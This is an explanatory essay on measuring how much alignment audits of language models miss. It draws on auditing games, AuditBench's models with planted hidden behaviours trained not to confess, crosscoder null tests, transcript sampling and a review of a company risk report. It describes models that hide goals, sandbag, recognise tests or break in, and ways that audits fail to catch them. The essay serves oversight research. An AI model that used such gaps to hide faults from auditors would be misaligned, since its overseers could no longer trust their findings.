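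Auditors can provide some of this feedback themselves. When a log, an ablation or a later incident settles a flag, whoever reviewed it should receive the result and the evidence. If reviewers get results only for the flags they escalated, they will learn about their false alarms but never their misses, and will probably become more reluctant to escalate. Auditors should therefore also recheck a random sample of dismissed flags. Mixing known cases into the queue would give reviewers feedback on misses and make real-looking problems less rare.

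## Measuring what the audit missed

An audit can meet a strict limit on false flags and still miss almost every problem. Suppose 200 of a model's million transcripts contain real deception, and the audit flags ten transcripts, nine of them correctly. Its precision is 90%, but its recall is 4.5%.

Reviewers can estimate precision by reading the flags. Recall also depends on the problems that nobody flagged, and in a real audit nobody knows how many there are. An auditor can test the pipeline on models with planted faults, or use samples to estimate how many problems the audit missed in a real model.

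### The 2025 auditing game

Anthropic's auditing game set the pattern for tests with planted behaviours. One group trained a model to secretly exploit errors in reward models, and four teams investigated it without being told how it was trained. The first group then graded the teams' reports against the behaviour it had planted. Only one team failed, and it was the only one without access to the training data. On the best team, one researcher took 90 minutes to find the training documents that revealed the behaviour. The team gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and searched through the features that became active.

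Anthropic later found that this search hadn't needed interpretability, because an ordinary search for training documents close in meaning to the same sentence worked equally well. SAEs did better when the starting point was less revealing. A search based on the model's chocolate omelette recipe returned only more recipes, but the features active while the model wrote the recipe included some for reward model errors. Turning those features on and off showed that they caused the model to add the chocolate.

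Three successes among four teams are too little evidence to conclude that audits have a recall of 75%. Even if the teams' results were independent, they would be compatible with any success rate from 19% to 99%, and all four teams were looking for the same fault. The teams also knew that something was wrong with the model, so the game couldn't measure how often they would flag a harmless one.

### AuditBench

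*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to 56 models, all based on Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. The researchers made four models for each behaviour by combining two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to confess.

To plant a behaviour, they trained the model either on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or on 40,000 invented documents that described it. To prevent confessions, they trained the model to imitate answers that another model had edited to remove the confession. In the stronger version, they also penalised the original confessions.

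An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then chatted with each model, usually with one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran every combination of model and tool 16 times.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with many prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
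| Model writes the user's next message, with many prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Forced opening words for the answer, with many prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only prompts and answers. Their success comes from the helper model, because without it the same techniques scored about as well as ordinary chat.

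Tools that read or change activations did less well, and their value depended on how the researchers had trained the model. In models trained on documents, with the weaker protection against confessing, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. In models trained on conversations, the rate stayed at about 34%. SAEs helped little with any type of model. Tools that had helped with the easier models often lowered the success rate on the harder ones.

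The performance of prompting tools also depended on the training method. The best one succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents. Its advantage was modest on models trained on conversations, and largely disappeared with the stronger protection against confessing. An auditor who reports recall on planted faults should therefore also report how the faults were planted.

The average also hides large differences between behaviours. Petri's summaries lowered the overall success rate, but they increased the number of runs in which the investigator identified excessive deference to users from 17 to 41 out of 64. For a behaviour concerning animal welfare, the summaries reduced the number from 60 to 37.

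Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool can produce good evidence without helping the investigator, who sometimes didn't use the tool enough, couldn't separate signal from noise, or failed to turn the evidence into a correct guess. A detector's recall on its own can therefore be much higher than the recall of the audit that uses it.

The poor result for SAEs applies to one way of using them. The tool showed the investigator features from 50 generic prompts, which may never have triggered a behaviour that appears only in special situations. None of the 13 tool configurations gave access to the training data, which had been crucial in the 2025 game. A stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5 might also get more out of the same features.

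AuditBench measures recall but not precision. An investigator with one right guess and nine wrong ones gets a full score. All 56 models have a planted fault, so an investigator that always reports a problem is never wrong to do so.

### Clean models

To measure false accusations, an auditor can run the same pipeline on models without a planted fault. Such a model may have other faults, but any report of the planted behaviour is false. The investigators shouldn't know which models are clean, since people who expect a fault are more likely to find one. The test also needs many clean models, because even if an audit of 20 produces no false accusations, the 95% upper limit on its false accusation rate is about 14%.

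Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, report a test of this kind for model diffing. Their method looks for what changed when someone fine-tuned a model on a narrow topic. Such changes can be small, so a standard crosscoder gains little by representing them and may use its features for what the two models share. Like a dedicated feature crosscoder, the Delta-Crosscoder reserves part of its dictionary for features that the models don't share. It also adds a term to the training objective,

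‖(b − a) − (Dᵇ − Dᵃ)z‖²

where a and b are the activations before and after fine-tuning, z contains the strengths of the unshared features, and the columns of Dᵃ and Dᵇ are their directions in the two models. The term is small only if the unshared features account for the difference between the models.

For the null test, the researchers compared Llama 3.1 8B with an identical copy of itself. The relative length of each unshared feature's two directions was between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means they are equally long. None of the features stood out, and the researchers found nothing when they steered with them.

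Comparing two identical models is the easiest null test possible, because they produce identical activations on the same text, so b − a is always zero and there is no difference to misinterpret. In practice, an auditor compares models that differ in many harmless ways. A harder test would be to fine-tune one copy on ordinary data, such as cooking advice, and count how many of the resulting differences the pipeline reports as faults.

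The paper also compares "false positives" on ten models with known changes, including models trained to give risky financial advice or to believe false facts. It reports 0% for the Delta-Crosscoder and 40% to 60% for three older crosscoder designs. But it counts a false positive whenever a method finds no feature that affects the planted behaviour, so these figures are closer to miss rates. The paper gives one of the older designs five successes in one place and four in another, so its rate could be 50% or 60%. The Delta-Crosscoder's ten successes in ten are compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 26%.

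The paper gives some evidence of false positives in the usual sense. Kassem and colleagues tested the three highest-ranked features for each model and report that in most cases only the top one affected the behaviour. If all three counted as flags, about two thirds would be false in those cases. The extra checking takes little time because there are only three candidates per model.

### Planted faults and natural ones

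The main objection to all these tests is that planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Training a model on thousands of examples of one behaviour can leave traces that ordinary training doesn't. Sheshadri and colleagues cite earlier work in which simple interpretability methods revealed what some document-trained models had learned. Planted faults can also be harder to find, since standard crosscoders missed several of the planted changes in the Delta-Crosscoder study. Recall measured on planted faults could therefore be too high for one tool and too low for another.

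Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real user conversations, and collected 30 answers to each. A Claude model looked for unexpected behaviour in the answers, and an investigator agent then edited the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to find the cause.

In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function's output in 26 of 30 answers. The call randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but the model gave other ranges, such as 2 to 9. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min". When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", only one of 30 answers contained the error, so the names had caused most of the errors.

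The researchers turned these experiments into a prediction test. A predictor model reads the original transcript and a proposed edit, and estimates the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. The right answer is yes if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and no if the change was 15 points or less. A tool that explains the behaviour should improve the predictions.

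The researchers tried SAEs, natural language autoencoders and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations. In tests with two target models and predictors from three companies, none of the three tools gave better predictions than reading the transcript alone. Claude Fable 5 spent a night adjusting the prompts and settings for each tool, also without success. The tools improved some predictions, but they misled the predictor about as much as they helped it.

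One likely reason is that the tools mostly listed concepts without connecting them. Their output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the resulting behaviour. But among the edits that changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output explicitly described one as causing the other in only 0.6% of cases. The predictor had to guess the connection from concepts that appeared near each other.

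This result weakens the case that success in auditing games carries over to natural behaviour. It doesn't measure recall, because the predictor was given the behaviour to explain and didn't have to discover it. The models also weren't trained to hide the causes, so the transcript may have contained most of the useful evidence. In an audit of a deceptive model, the transcript could be much less informative and the activations more valuable. The researchers excluded tools that change activations, such as steering, because using them could come close to running the experiment itself.

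The same pipeline could supply auditors with natural test cases. A complete investigation costs about $1 to $2, so a thousand would cost at most around $2,000. The collection would still favour problems that a model can notice by reading answers, and it would miss faults that leave no visible trace.

Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. The training improved predictions on new investigations and on a different kind of test, in which the researchers removed a hint from the prompt. Training models to explain their behaviour in their own words had mixed results. Even a model that predicts its own behaviour well may not report a fault it has learned to hide.

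### Sampling the unflagged transcripts

For the model under audit, the most direct check is to read a random sample of the transcripts that nobody flagged. If a share p of all unflagged transcripts contain a problem, the chance that a random sample of n contains none is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the reader finds no problems in the sample, setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit on p of about 3/n, with 95% confidence.

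If a random sample of 3,000 unflagged transcripts contains no problems, the upper limit on the problem rate is about 0.1%. A million unflagged transcripts could therefore contain up to 1,000 problems. If the audit had confirmed 50 problems among its flags, its recall could be as low as 5%. Reading the sample at ten minutes per transcript would take 500 hours, and lowering the limit to one in 100,000 would require a sample of 300,000 transcripts.

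The limit also assumes that reviewers recognise every problem they read. If they miss 30%, the limit rises from 1,000 to about 1,400. When a model deliberately underperforms on a test, the transcript may show no sign of it, in which case a larger sample wouldn't help.

A small random sample limits the possible number of missed cases more tightly when there are fewer unflagged transcripts. In Anthropic's check of Mythos Preview for deliberate underperformance, the automated grader left 980 transcripts unflagged. If someone had read 100 of them at random and found no missed cases, they could have concluded with 95% confidence that the grader missed at most about 27.

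The auditor can also sample more heavily where problems are more likely. Suppose reviewers read 1,500 of the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged transcripts and find six real problems, which suggests about 40 in that group. They read another 1,500 from the remaining 990,000 and find none. The auditor learns that the cutoff is too strict, which a simple random sample would probably not have shown. But the upper limit on real problems in the remaining transcripts is now almost 2,000, because only half the sample came from them.

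Sampling the transcripts an audit covered cannot reveal problems in those it left out. Anthropic's first search for break-ins by its models covered 141,000 transcripts but missed the fourth break-in, which happened in January, because the relevant transcripts were not among them. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company noticed the gap in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an organisation that independently evaluates AI models.

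### Known cases in the queue

Auditors can measure recall by inserting known cases, called seeds, instead of searching for rare natural problems. An auditor might add 100 transcripts with known faults at the start of the pipeline. If the software flags 60 of them and reviewers recognise 51 of those 60, the software's recall on the seeds is 60%, the reviewers' is 85%, and the whole audit's is 51%. Because the software missed 40 seeds and the reviewers missed only 9, improving the software would help more than adding a second reviewer.

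A small set of seeds gives only a rough estimate of recall. If reviewers recognise 34 of 40 seeds, their true recall could be from about 70% to 94%. If they also confirmed 17 real problems, the best estimate is that the queue contained 20, but it could have contained 24.

The estimate applies to real problems only if the seeds are about as hard to find as those problems. Old confirmed cases are convenient, but earlier audits managed to detect all of them. Invented cases may have an artificial style that reviewers learn to recognise. A mix of both, with some cases written to be subtle, gives a better test, and the auditor should report recall separately for each type.

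Seeds can also help reviewers notice real problems, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. But if the auditor stops adding seeds, recall may fall below the measured level. The auditor needs to record every seed so that none ends up among the audit's findings or in a calibration set.

### Estimating the total from two detectors

Two detectors that search the same transcripts can also give an estimate of how many problems both have missed. Suppose detector A finds 30 real problems, B finds 20, and 12 are on both lists. B found 40% of A's problems. If the detectors work independently, B should also have found about 40% of all problems, which puts the total at 50. Together they found 38, so about 12 remain. In general, the estimated total is

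n₁n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of real problems found by each detector and m is the number found by both. Ecologists use the same formula to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. Reviewers have to confirm the flags first, because false flags make the lists longer without adding much to the overlap, and so inflate the estimate.

The formula's weak point is its assumption that the two detectors find problems independently. Suppose a model has 50 obvious problems and 50 subtle ones, and each detector finds 80% of the obvious ones but only 10% of the subtle ones. Each finds 45, with 32 or 33 in common. The formula then gives a total of about 62. The detectors have found about 57 between them, so the estimate leaves only about five still to find, when there are more than 40. Two language models reading the same text are likely to produce this kind of underestimate.

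Detectors with different strengths can produce the opposite error. In AuditBench, ordinary chat was better at revealing the animal welfare behaviour, and Petri's summaries were better at revealing deference to users. Two such methods would find few of the same problems, so the formula could overestimate the total. An auditor can reduce both errors by making a separate estimate for each kind of problem, if there are enough cases of each.

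Anthropic's later, much larger search found all four known break-ins again. This is encouraging, but finding four out of four is compatible with a recall as low as 47%, even if each break-in had an equal and independent chance of being found. Anthropic also knew about all four when it designed the search, so they are a weaker test than new cases would have been.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

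Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that its models are "very unlikely" to have severe and pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about. It bases this partly on experience with earlier models and with training processes designed to produce misalignment, and partly on its assessment of the current models. How strongly that assessment supports the claim depends on its recall, because finding no serious fault is weak evidence if the assessment would probably have missed one.

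Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious hidden fault, and the audit finds nothing. If the audit would have caught such a fault 90% of the time, the probability falls to about 1%. If the audit would have caught it only 10% of the time, the probability falls to about 9%, so the clean result barely changes the auditor's estimate.

METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought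 its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they did not test the company's detectors themselves. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during the publication process.

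Anthropic lists related limitations in its report. Its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and some may have faults that appear only in certain situations and are harder to find than it expects. Either could make recall lower in real use than in tests, because a model that recognises a test can behave well throughout it, and a fault with a rare trigger may never appear in the transcripts that auditors sample.

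In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them. Cotra wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can judge it. For an audit, that evidence could include the results for every type of seed, the number of unflagged transcripts people read, and a description of the transcripts the search did not cover.
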